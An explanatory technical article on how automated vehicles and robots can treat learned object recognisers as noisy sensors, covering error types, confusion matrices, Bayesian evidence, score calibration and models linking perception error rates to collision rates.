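# Learned perception as one noisy sensor in robots and automated vehicles

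## What a learned recogniser does inside a robot or an automated car

A recogniser is a trained model, today almost always a neural network, that takes in sensor data and outputs which objects are present and their classes. Automated cars, delivery robots and warehouse vehicles depend on recognisers because nobody has written rules by hand that identify pedestrians from pixels reliably enough for driving. Developers instead train a network on many labelled examples. The trained network is usually right but sometimes wrong, and developers plan for its errors. *Perception component design*, a document for the open-source automated-driving system Autoware, lists "error-free recognition" as a non-goal of the component itself and leaves users to build towards it.

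Engineers worked with imperfect sensors long before they had neural networks. Radar signals scatter and wheel sensors drift, so the surrounding software checks, smooths and combines their readings. Many engineers now treat a learned recogniser as another noisy sensor. If this approach works, how often the recogniser errs should matter more than which images it gets wrong. Whether it works depends on how closely a recogniser resembles an ordinary sensor, which is easier to judge after following one image through a car.

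### From pixels to brakes

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street, and a pedestrian ahead is about to step off the kerb. The car's camera takes a picture. A sensor's reading at one moment, such as this picture, is called a frame. The computer receives this frame as a grid of perhaps two million pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue.

Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes how version 2.0.0 of that system detects objects. In the camera-only configuration, a network takes images from six cameras and produces a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's position, orientation and size, which together define a box in space. It also gives a class, from a fixed list of twelve that includes car, bus, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown", and a score that is higher when the network's evidence for the object is stronger. The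 entry for a pedestrian might read: pedestrian, 30 m ahead, 2 m to the right, 1.7 m tall, score 0.82. The software drops entries that score below a cut-off, which is 0.2 for this camera network and 0.35 for the default network that works on lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

The recogniser handles each frame separately, so a tracker maintains a track for each object, which is a running estimate of its position, speed and class. When new detections arrive, the tracker first moves its existing tracks forward to the time of the new frame. It then matches detections to tracks, corrects the matched tracks, deletes stale ones and starts new ones for unmatched detections. In Autoware's scheme, a single detection gives an object's position but not its speed, so the tracker estimates speed from a series of detections. By default, Autoware's tracker sends out its results ten times a second,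 and the car in the example moves 1.4 m between updates.

A prediction step then extends each track into the future, using the lanes on the map, and passes the result to the planner, which chooses the vehicle's next movement. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a planner built at the driver-assistance company Mobileye that makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds, each time laying out a path that may reach ten seconds ahead. In the classical arrangement, as summarised in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the last stage is control, which converts the chosen path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. If the pedestrian's predicted path crosses the car's, the planner should choose a path that slows the car, and the control stage then applies the brakes.

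Autoware handles traffic lights differently. The map already holds their positions, so the software projects each light on the route into the camera image to get a rough region. One network then finds the exact lamp within that region, and another classifies its colour and arrows. A further step uses lidar to mark lights that an object hides from the camera.

The planner also receives data that no recogniser has labelled. On cars with lidar, Autoware sends it the raw points that do not belong to the ground. If the recogniser fails to report a pedestrian, the planner may therefore still detect an unlabelled obstacle from these points.

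### Four kinds of error

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write the output of perception as OM = W + E. W is the set of real objects around the car, OM (the "object map") is the set that the planner receives, and E is the difference. The planner responds only to OM. They divide E into four kinds, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues arrive at nearly the same four.

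A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the recogniser does not report. For example, a pedestrian steps into the road and the recogniser's list of objects has no entry for her. How much a miss matters depends heavily on the situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a system that misses a slower car 100 m ahead in one frame and detects it 100 milliseconds later, and they note that nobody in the vehicle would notice the difference.

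A ghost is a false positive, a reported object that does not exist. On an empty motorway lane, the recogniser reports a stationary car and the planner brakes hard, which the driver behind has no reason to expect. At low speed, the same ghost would be only a nuisance.

A wrong measurement occurs when the recogniser detects a real object but reports the wrong position or speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which a car drives at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car must immediately start braking at about 3 m/s². If the vehicle is on the roadside, the car can carry on. The two positions may differ by only 5 m, about 3% of the distance, which would seem a very small measurement error. They conclude that sideways position should be measured relative to the lane, in fractions of its width,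 because the planner's choice depends on where the object is relative to the lane.

In the last kind of error, the recogniser finds an object in the right place but gets its meaning wrong, such as reporting a red traffic light as green. If it gets the object's class wrong, such as labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian, the error is a misclassification. Piazzoni and colleagues ask how much that mistake matters if the car brakes for the supposed pedestrian and so avoids the cyclist. They give no general answer, since a worse confusion of classes could just as well lead to an unsafe response.

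### What engineers mean by a noisy sensor

A wheel encoder counts marks on a disc as the wheel turns. If the wheel measures 2 m around and the disc has 1,000 marks, each mark stands for 2 mm of travel, so the encoder cannot measure travel more finely than that. A radar sends out radio waves and works out distance from the time the echo takes, and repeated readings of the same parked car scatter a little around the true distance. In the simplest description, each reading equals the true value plus a random error. The errors average out to zero, their typical size is known, and each is unrelated to the one before. Under those conditions, the average of a hundred readings of a fixed distance has a tenth of the scatter of a single reading.

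Ordinary sensors meet those conditions only in part. If a tyre has worn to a circumference 1% smaller than the software assumes, the encoder overstates every kilometre by 10 m, and averaging doesn't remove the error. Irrelevant metal objects can cause false detections in radar, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out. So when engineers call a device a noisy sensor, they mean that no single reading counts as the truth, and that they have some description of its errors that the rest of the system can use. They rarely mean that the errors are purely random.

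Some of a recogniser's output, such as an object's position, fits this description easily. In simulated tests with a pedestrian on the road, Piazzoni and colleagues disturbed the reported position much as one would model a radar, with random errors of up to 12% in distance (one standard deviation) and up to 1.5 degrees in direction. At 50 m that is 6 m along the line of sight and 1.3 m across it. Misses, ghosts and wrong meanings fit less well. The plus sign in W + E applies to them only loosely, because W is a list, and a missing pedestrian is not a small quantity added to the right answer.

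A network's errors are also harder to describe than an encoder's. An engineer can read the encoder's 2 mm off the drawing of the disc, but no comparable calculation gives the chance that a network will miss a person in a dark coat at dusk. Piazzoni and colleagues say this chance may depend on the object's distance, size, class, colour and material, on how many sensors cover that spot, and on light and fog. They propose fitting an error model to data by comparing what perception reports with what was really there. The model would have separate parts for behaviour over time, for zones around the car and for conditions such as darkness. It would still be an estimate, and could be badly wrong in conditions that the data did not include.

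The score is also not necessarily a probability, so a score of 0.8 may not mean that eight in ten such reports are correct. Autoware has a setting for each detector that controls whether the tracker relies on the detector's stated probability that an object exists.

The most troublesome difference is that a recogniser's errors can repeat. Once trained, a network normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same pixels. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are often nearly identical, so whatever made the network miss a pedestrian in the first, such as her coat against a dark hedge, is usually still there in the second. Small changes in an image do sometimes flip the network's answer, and then the errors look like flicker. But the averaging argument needs errors to be independent from one reading to the next, and an engineer has to check this for a recogniser rather than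 assume it.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

All of this assumes a recogniser whose output people can inspect. A modular system has one, because recognition, prediction, planning and control are separate parts, and each passes the next a result that a person can read, such as a list of boxes. Autoware is a current example. According to its *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the modular stack with rule-based planning is still the default in version 2.0.0, although many of its perception modules are already learned networks. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), head of onboard autonomy at General Motors, writes that modular designs are easy to inspect and to test part by part but cope poorly with new places and rare situations.

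In an end-to-end system, one network, or several trained together as one, maps sensor data to a path or to driving commands. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes such a model. It takes images from several cameras and a record of the car's own recent motion, and generates a short piece of reasoning in words, followed by a path. The path has 64 points, ten per second, covering about six seconds, each with a position and a heading. In road tests the whole calculation took 99 milliseconds. The model does not have to produce a list of objects with scores at any stage. A later version, Alpamayo 1.5, can generate several alternative paths for the same scene, but *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) reports that the released model attaches no cost, confidence or likelihood for ranking them. The paper's test scores are for the first path the model generated.

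One argument for joining the parts, raised in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that a perception module trained by itself may be optimised for a detection benchmark that has little to do with good planning. The same survey notes that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, and that many systems described this way keep considerable internal structure. Even the NVIDIA paper calls its design "modular", meaning that developers can swap the language model at its core.

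Several companies have settled on designs between these extremes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network trained end to end whose perception part fuses camera, lidar and radar data. It still outputs explicit objects, alongside internal numerical codes that only other parts of the network can use, and a separate layer on the car checks each proposed path. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says it found large numbers of small specialised modules impossible to maintain and considers a single network from pixels to steering too opaque to trust. Agarwal describes a similar mixture for General Motors, in which a jointly trained system keeps readable tracks and maps. The companies are describing their own products, and none of the three documents gives an error rate for the recognition inside. They do show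 that explicit lists of objects have survived the move towards larger networks, at least at these two firms. Engineers can treat such a list as a sensor reading, whereas a purely end-to-end car gives them only the path to check.

### How often, and singly or together

Treating a recogniser as a noisy sensor requires knowing how often it is wrong and whether its errors occur singly or together.

An error rate alone does not show how long a recogniser's misses last. At ten frames a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames. If there is always one car ahead and the recogniser misses it in 1% of frames, it misses 360 frames an hour. If those misses are isolated, each lasts a tenth of a second, and at 50 km/h the automated car travels 1.4 m before the next report arrives. If the same 360 misses fall in twelve unbroken runs of thirty frames, the car ahead is missing from the reports for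 three seconds at a time, during which the automated car travels 42 m.

In simulation, Piazzoni and colleagues replaced the perception in Apollo, an open-source driving system, with an artificial source of errors. The car followed another vehicle to a red light while detections dropped out at random. Collisions fell as the car ahead was detected more often, up to a detection rate of roughly 75%, beyond which further improvement made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short. The 75% figure comes from artificial errors fed to one planner, so it should not be applied to other vehicles.

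In the same study, brief failures were dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The simulated perception detected her in every frame but repeatedly failed to link her to her earlier positions, so she kept appearing as a new object with no known speed. As the chance of this failure approached one half per frame, the planner could no longer predict where she was heading, and the car did not brake.

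## Turning a recogniser's answer into evidence

When a recogniser reports a pedestrian at the kerb, the weight of that report depends on how often the recogniser reports one when a pedestrian is there and how often it does so when nobody is. Engineers estimate both frequencies by testing the recogniser on images that people have labelled.

### From a table of mistakes to a measurement model

A measurement model gives the probability of each possible reading for each true state of the world. For a wheel encoder, it can be a narrow bell curve around the true distance. A recogniser outputs classes, so its measurement model is a table. Engineers build the table by counting how often the recogniser reports each class for objects of each true class. These counts form the confusion matrix, and dividing each count by the total for its true class gives the probabilities.

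In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, an experimental network at Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from a camera image. They sorted headings into three classes, numbered 0 to 2, and counted the results for 11,108 images.

| True class | Reported as 0 | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 | Images |
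|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| 1 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) | 2,101 |
| 2 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

The rows are the measurement model. When the true class is 1, TaxiNet reports 1 in 95.7% of images. But in the column for reports of 1, only 2,010 of the 4,360 images (46%) were class 1, because class 0 was much more common in the test set and TaxiNet often reported it as class 1. If the three classes had been equally common, the figure would have been 70%. The 46% will not hold at an airport with a different mix of headings, although the rows may.

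Some papers swap the table's rows and columns. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) puts the true classes in the columns, so it is worth checking whether the rows or the columns of a published matrix add up to 100%.

The zero in the table also needs care, because if the true rate of that mistake were one in a thousand, a test of 2,101 images would still contain no example of it about 12% of the time. An engineer who enters a probability of zero treats the mistake as impossible, and no later evidence can correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and anything multiplied by zero stays zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat all the probabilities in the table as estimates, and use the counts to calculate confidence intervals for the results they derive from those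 estimates.

A detector also needs a class for "nothing there". In Badithela and colleagues' example, a car approaches a patch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. A miss is a patch with a pedestrian reported as empty, and a ghost is an empty patch reported as a pedestrian. This works because the patch is fixed in advance. A whole street has no natural number of empty places, so a ghost rate per empty place is meaningful only after the engineer has divided the street into places, such as grid cells.

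### What one report is worth

Write P(report | pedestrian) for the probability of a report given that a pedestrian is there. Bayes' rule says that the probability of a pedestrian after a report is

P(pedestrian | report) = P(report | pedestrian) × P(pedestrian) / P(report).

The same rule gives the probability that the place is empty after a report. Dividing one by the other cancels P(report), which is awkward to calculate, and leaves the odds form:

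odds after = odds before × P(report | pedestrian) / P(report | empty).

The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, and it contains all the evidence the report adds.

If a recogniser reports 90% of pedestrians and falsely reports one in 5% of empty places, the likelihood ratio of a report is 0.90/0.05 = 18. If 1% of such places hold a pedestrian, a report moves the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of 15.4%. The probability is this low because most places are empty. Of 10,000 places, 100 hold a pedestrian and the recogniser reports 90 of them. The other 9,900 are empty and produce 495 false reports, so only 90 of the 585 reports are correct.

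The absence of a report is evidence as well. Its likelihood ratio is the chance of silence when a pedestrian is there over the chance of silence when the place is empty, 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Silence therefore cuts the odds to roughly a tenth, and the 1% falls to 0.11%. The results depend heavily on the starting probability, or prior:

| Prior | After a report | After no report |
|---|---|---|
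| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% |

The prior can come from a map that marks a crossing, or from the track so far. A tracker can repeat the update at every frame, using the previous result as the new prior, as long as each frame provides new evidence.

Halving the ghost rate to 2.5% doubles the likelihood ratio of a report from 18 to 36 and raises the probability that the reported object is real from 15% to 27%. Halving the miss rate only raises the ratio to 19. After a non-report, however, halving the miss rate halves the remaining odds that an object is there, while halving the ghost rate hardly changes them. A team should therefore work on ghosts first if it wants to trust its reports, and on misses if it wants to trust that a road is empty when nothing is reported.

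Whether a 15% chance of being real is enough to act on a report depends on how much worse a missed object is than a false alarm. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, express this as λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. If a report has probability p of being real, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is λp for dropping it and 1 − p for keeping it. Keeping it is at least as good as dropping it when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). At 15.4%, that requires a λ of at least about 5.5, so someone who would accept ten false alarms per avoided miss would keep the report.

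An emergency stop in traffic, however, has far more serious consequences than keeping a report on a list. At ten frames a second, a 5% ghost rate means 1,800 frames an hour with a ghost in a single empty place, and a car that braked hard for each would be undrivable. Waiting for the next frame takes only a tenth of a second. One report can reasonably start a track or make the planner ease off the throttle, but it should rarely be enough to trigger an action with serious consequences. The exception is when a pedestrian is so close that there is no time to wait for another frame.

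### What a score of 0.8 should mean

So far a report has been a plain yes or no. A cut-off discards most of the information in the score, because a report at 0.95 then counts the same as one at 0.36. Engineers can use the score as a probability only if the recogniser is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors perform on unfamiliar data, gives the usual definition of calibration, under which predictions with a score of 0.8, for example, are right about 80% of the time.

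Many tests count a detection as right if it has the correct class and its box overlaps the real object's box by at least half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Tests in three dimensions may use the distance between the centres of the two boxes instead of overlap.

To measure calibration, testers sort the detections into bins by score. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of detections that were right, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections. Suppose a recogniser makes 1,000 detections. In one bin, 600 have an average score of 0.9 but only 480 of them (80%) are right, a gap of 10 percentage points. In another, 400 have an average score of 0.4 and 160 of them (40%) are right, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

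This number has two weaknesses. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that it depends on which low-scoring detections the tester discards before calculating it. One detector ranked worst of five with a cut-off of 0.3 but beat its best rival with a cut-off of 0.7. The number also covers only the boxes that the detector reports, as *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) points out, so it does not count missed objects.

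Both weaknesses matter when reading *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), in which Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The smallest, YOLOv8n, had a calibration error below 2 points in every condition, yet at night it found only five of 57 buses. The average error over many detections can also stay small because most of them are low-scoring boxes, and nearly all of those are wrong, as their scores suggest. Faster R-CNN and DETR had calibration errors of 20 and 44 points even in clear weather, and both got worse in all four test conditions.

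A calibrated score already includes a prior, the share of real objects among the candidate boxes in the calibration data, and an engineer needs to divide it out before using the score as evidence in Bayes' rule. Suppose that share was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the image multiplied the odds by 16. On a road where only 2% of candidates are real, the same evidence gives odds of 16 to 49, or a probability of about 25%. Multiplying the road's prior odds by the score's odds of 4 to 1 would wrongly apply both priors.

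### Correcting the score

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A network computes each score from an internal number called the logit, which is the logarithm of the score's odds. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant, T, and converts the result back into a score. With T = 2, each score's odds become their square root, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3). Engineers choose the T that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled images, which must be images that the network did not train on. The correction doesn't change the order of the detections, so it doesn't find pedestrians that the network missed. It also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, however wrong that score may be.

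Two slightly more flexible methods avoid that last limitation. Platt scaling both stretches and shifts the logits. Isotonic regression maps old scores to new ones with any curve that never goes down. Kuzucu and colleagues compared both methods with standard temperature scaling on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, using a stricter measure that compares each score with how well the box overlaps the real object. The error was 20.3 points without correction, 20.9 with temperature scaling, 9.6 with Platt scaling and 9.0 with isotonic regression.

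The choice of calibration images mattered at least as much. A detector had an ordinary calibration error of 12.8 points on COCO, a dataset of everyday objects, before correction. Isotonic regression fitted on held-out COCO images reduced the error to 1.3 points. The same method fitted on images from another dataset raised it from 12.8 to 14.2.

It is less clear how well a sound correction holds up when conditions change. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a six-camera detector under unchanged conditions and then with ten kinds of artificial corruption applied to the sensor data. In a separate test, they trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Their own method estimates how familiar each detection's internal features are from training and adjusts the score accordingly. The table gives the calibration error in percentage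 points, with a separate correction for each class of object.

| Test conditions | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Isotonic with familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted sensor data | 13.0 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Boston to Singapore | 10.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The paper describes the ordinary corrections as nearly useless under corruption. That fits the versions that apply one correction to all classes, where isotonic regression only reduced the error from 13.0 to 12.0, but the class-by-class version still removed over 40% of the error. Familiarity helped noticeably in Singapore but very little with corrupted data.

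In Kuzucu and colleagues' tests, a correction fitted on clear street scenes also worked fairly well in artificial fog, where the scores had an error of 10.0 points, compared with 18.5 uncorrected. On a large set of everyday photographs from a different source, it made the error slightly worse. These results suggest that a good correction usually still helps after a moderate change in conditions but no longer makes the score a dependable probability. The detector itself still performed worse in the fog, where a combined measure of missed objects, false detections and loosely fitting boxes rose from 56.8 to 69.5.

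### Why one average matrix misleads

The 90% in the worked example is an average over the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are a representative sample of what the camera will see and that the mix of scenes does not change, but on a road it changes all the time.

Suppose the recogniser finds 98% of nearby pedestrians and 74% of distant ones, and two thirds of the pedestrians in the test set were near, so its average detection rate is 90%. If the false-alarm rate is 5% at both distances, the likelihood ratio of a report is 19.6 near the car and 14.8 far away, and using the 18 calculated from the average rate does little harm. The likelihood ratio of no report is 0.021 near the car and 0.27 far away, so the 0.105 calculated from the average rate is too high nearby and too low in the distance. A planner that uses it will be too unsure that the road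 just ahead is empty and too confident that the distant road is.

Darkness appears to have a similar effect. In Mahin and colleagues' study, the detector YOLO11m found 55% of people in clear daytime images and 36% at night. Its reports of people were correct about as often in both conditions, 75% of the time by day and 74% at night. The day and night images come from different datasets, so darkness may not be the only cause. Even if the detector never reported a person who wasn't there, a non-report would multiply the odds that a person is present by 0.45 in daylight and 0.64 at night, so an empty list from this detector alone would be very weak evidence at night that no one is there.

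Occlusion, where one object hides another, can remove the evidence altogether. If a van completely hides a place from the camera, the chance of a report is the same whether or not a pedestrian is behind the van. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the absence of a report is no evidence about whether a pedestrian is there. Partial occlusion can also make recognition much less reliable. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a car approaching a partly hidden stop sign at 30 mph in ideal weather, with several recognisers working together. The average probability they gave to the stop sign stayed at or near zero for a substantial part of the approach.

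The remedy is to keep several matrices and use the one that fits the situation. Distance is the easiest condition to add, because the software has the distance to the place in question. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measures the average quality of detections at each distance and how much that quality varies. It finds that the variation also changes with distance, which a curve of averages alone would not show.

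The error model from Piazzoni and colleagues divides the area around the car into zones according to sensor coverage. It uses different error figures for zones that both camera and lidar can see and zones that only one of them covers, and it returns no objects in blind spots. *PEM* (2023), a later version of that model, recommends separate figures for each level of occlusion. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) maps such figures around the vehicle. In its lidar data, largely hidden objects had a higher miss rate than fully visible ones, and misses were slightly more common in front of the vehicle and on its right.

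According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), detectors' confidence scores are generally less well calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) accounts for this by correcting each score using the position and size of the bounding box as well as the score itself.

Adapting to the weather is harder. In early results from Taylor and colleagues, a score cut-off chosen to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days missed 28–36% at night. Separate cut-offs for night-time conditions brought the misses back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. With so many false alarms, a detection reported without its score is of little use. The car must also identify which condition it is in, and the team's attempts to recognise the weather from the camera alone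 failed to distinguish fog.

Each extra condition also leaves fewer examples for each matrix. In the night images from Mahin and colleagues' test, YOLO11m found five of the 22 trucks, a detection rate of 23%, but with so few trucks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 43%. A smooth curve over distance needs fewer examples than a separate matrix for every ten metres, though it relies on the recogniser getting worse gradually.

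## How often errors happen, and why users ask about that first

Error figures broken down by distance, light and weather help a planner decide how much to trust each report. Passengers usually start with the simpler question of how often the car will get something wrong. Fleet operators ask this too, and both groups have good reasons to ask.

### The case for counting errors

Passengers can't choose which images reach the camera or tell which ones the recogniser will get wrong. The number of errors they should expect is the error rate multiplied by the hours they ride. If a certain error happens once per 1,000 hours and a passenger rides for 300 hours a year, the expected number is 0.3 a year. This holds even if the errors are linked to one another, because expected values add up. The expected number is also the same for two recognisers that fail on completely different images, provided they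 fail equally often on the passenger's roads.

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average number of operating hours between two failures of a stated kind. If the MTBF is 1,000 hours, an operator with 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day should expect ten such failures a day. The operator can plan staff, repairs and insurance around that number without knowing where the next failure will happen.

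Some errors do more harm than others, so a fuller calculation is

expected harm per hour = errors per hour × average harm per error.

Where errors fall affects only the second factor, the average harm per error. If errors fall on frames regardless of what is at stake in them, that average is the same for any two recognisers, and the one that errs less often is safer. This comparison holds only if testers measure the error rate on the mix of scenes the user will meet, and if errors don't cluster where they do the most harm. An attacker who chooses the inputs would break both conditions.

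### Counting only the errors that change a decision

A raw error rate gives a missed car in a distant car park the same weight as a missed pedestrian in the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose judging perception by the decisions it leads to. Their planner gives every action a a quality Q(s, a), which depends on the true situation s, and picks the action with the highest quality, written π(s). Perception supplies only an estimate of the situation, ŝ, so the planner actually picks π(ŝ). The estimate is good enough if

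Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε.

The chosen action, judged in the true situation, must be at most ε worse than the best one, and the system may fail this test with a probability of at most δ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such a system "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. A ghost in a field beside the road does not affect the plan, so the loss is 0. If perception places a slower car at 110 m when it is actually at 100 m, the planner may start slowing a little late, for a loss of perhaps 0.02. If perception misses a stopped car in the lane, the planner carries on (quality 0.1) when it should have braked (quality 0.9), so the loss is 0.8. With ε set at 0.05, only the missed car counts.

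A designer can set several limits at once, for example a loss above 0.05 in at most one decision in 100 and a loss above 0.3 in at most one in 100,000. At ten decisions a second, even the second limit allows a serious mistake every 2.8 hours.

The definition still measures a frequency, because δ is a probability over a distribution of scenes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build that distribution from recordings of human drivers. If they recorded their own automated car instead, they would need new recordings after each change to the planner. They argue that any reasonable planner has only a minor effect on the mix of scenes, and that simple adjustments to the data can correct for it. The definition remains weak on rare scenes, because a system that never recognises an overturned lorry still meets it if overturned lorries appear in a smaller share of the scenes than δ.

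Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this definition for ride comfort and treat safety separately. For safety, they count safety-critical misses, in which perception makes a dangerous situation look safe, and safety-critical ghosts, in which it makes a safe situation look dangerous. They want accidents caused by such mistakes to occur less than once per billion hours of driving. People in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving, and the researchers assume that the public would want machines to do a thousand times better. An American who drives 300 hours a year would take about 3.3 million years to drive a billion hours.

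### From perception errors to collisions

Whether a perception error leads to a crash depends on the planner and the surrounding traffic, so the error rate has to be converted into a collision rate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this, developed at Intel and Mobileye. The paper defines an error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the car either makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one. A safety-relevant error is also severe if it can cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries.

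When one car follows another, testers can identify dangerous misjudgements by comparing the real gap, the reported gap and the smallest safe gap. An error counts if the real gap is smaller than the safe gap but the reported gap is larger. Suppose the safe gap is 60 m. If the real gap is 50 m and perception reports 58 m, the 8 m error does not count, because the planner still receives a gap that is too short. If the real gap is 58 m and perception reports 62 m, the error is only 4 m, but it counts. Testers treat a missed car as infinitely far away.

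Even a severe error causes a collision only in a dangerous situation. If the car ahead is pulling away, for instance, missing it may have no effect. Oboril and colleagues therefore multiply:

failure rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation.

The mean time between failures is the inverse of the total error rate, which is the rate of misses (objects the system fails to detect) plus the rate of ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there). The calculation can also be split by speed or type of road.

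For the second factor, they used the HighD dataset, 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or if the following car was faster and could reach it within five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
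| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 0.199. The paper's text gives 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone, but its later results fit 0.199. Most of the danger comes from approaching a slower car that holds a steady speed, which takes up 15.2% of the time between 100 and 130 km/h, compared with 2.1% behind a braking car.

The human baseline comes from German accident statistics. In 2019, drivers covered 252.8 billion km on German motorways and had 19,980 accidents with serious or fatal injuries, which is one per 130,000 hours of driving at an average of 100 km/h. Oboril and colleagues suggest that automated cars should be 10 to 100 times better than people, and they calculate how many severe misses that target allows.

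| Target time between severe collisions | Severe misses allowed per hour | One miss per |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ hours | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 hours |
| 10⁵ hours (about human level) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 hours |
| 10⁶ hours | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 hours |
| 10⁷ hours | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million hours |

They also calculated a collision rate from measured errors. They tested PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on 25,200 frames from the company Lyft, which cover 1.4 hours of driving. They found three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Seventeen frames in 1.4 hours is 12.1 errors per hour, although the paper prints "per second". Multiplying by 0.199 gives a severe collision about every 0.4 hours.

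No real car is that bad, and Oboril and colleagues present the result only as an illustration. PointPillars found about 90% of objects by itself, while a real car combines several sensors. The calculation also assumed that every missed car was standing still and that the automated car was driving at the speed limit. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from 0.4 to 6.3 per hour. Counting those events instead of the 17 frames would change the result to one collision every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats each frame as a new situation and ignores how long an error lasts.

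The formula is more useful than the Lyft figure because it shows how much it could matter where errors occur. Multiplying the two factors is correct only if errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in safe ones, as the paper assumes. In the worst case, every severe miss would happen in a dangerous situation, and the failure rate would be about five times the formula's result (1/0.199). That is a serious difference, but the error rates in the table above differ by a factor of 1,000, so on these motorways a large enough cut in the error rate would outweigh even this worst case.

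A recogniser's overall error rate is better evidence of how it performs in dangerous situations when those situations are common. If a situation takes up only one moment in 10,000, such as a child running out between parked cars, the error rate in that situation can be as much as 10,000 times the overall rate. A low overall error rate is then very weak evidence that the recogniser works when the child appears.

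### Misses and ghosts need separate rates

A single error rate also hides a choice. Raising the cut-off on a recogniser's scores removes ghosts but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose that during some period of driving a recogniser scores 200 real objects and 10,000 candidate boxes that contain nothing. With invented but plausible scores, the results might look like this:

| Cut-off | Misses | Ghosts | All errors |
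|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1,590 | 1,595 |
| Medium | 32 | 230 | 262 |
| High | 84 | 26 | 110 |
| Very high | 138 | 2 | 140 |

The high cut-off gives the fewest errors, but it misses 42% of the real objects. Empty boxes are so common here that reporting fewer objects usually lowers the total. The medium cut-off is best if one miss is as bad as ten false detections, and the low one is best if a miss is as bad as a hundred. A user who asks how often the system is wrong therefore needs at least the miss rate and the false detection rate, and some idea of how bad each error is. Only a better recogniser, or more evidence about each object, can reduce both rates at once.

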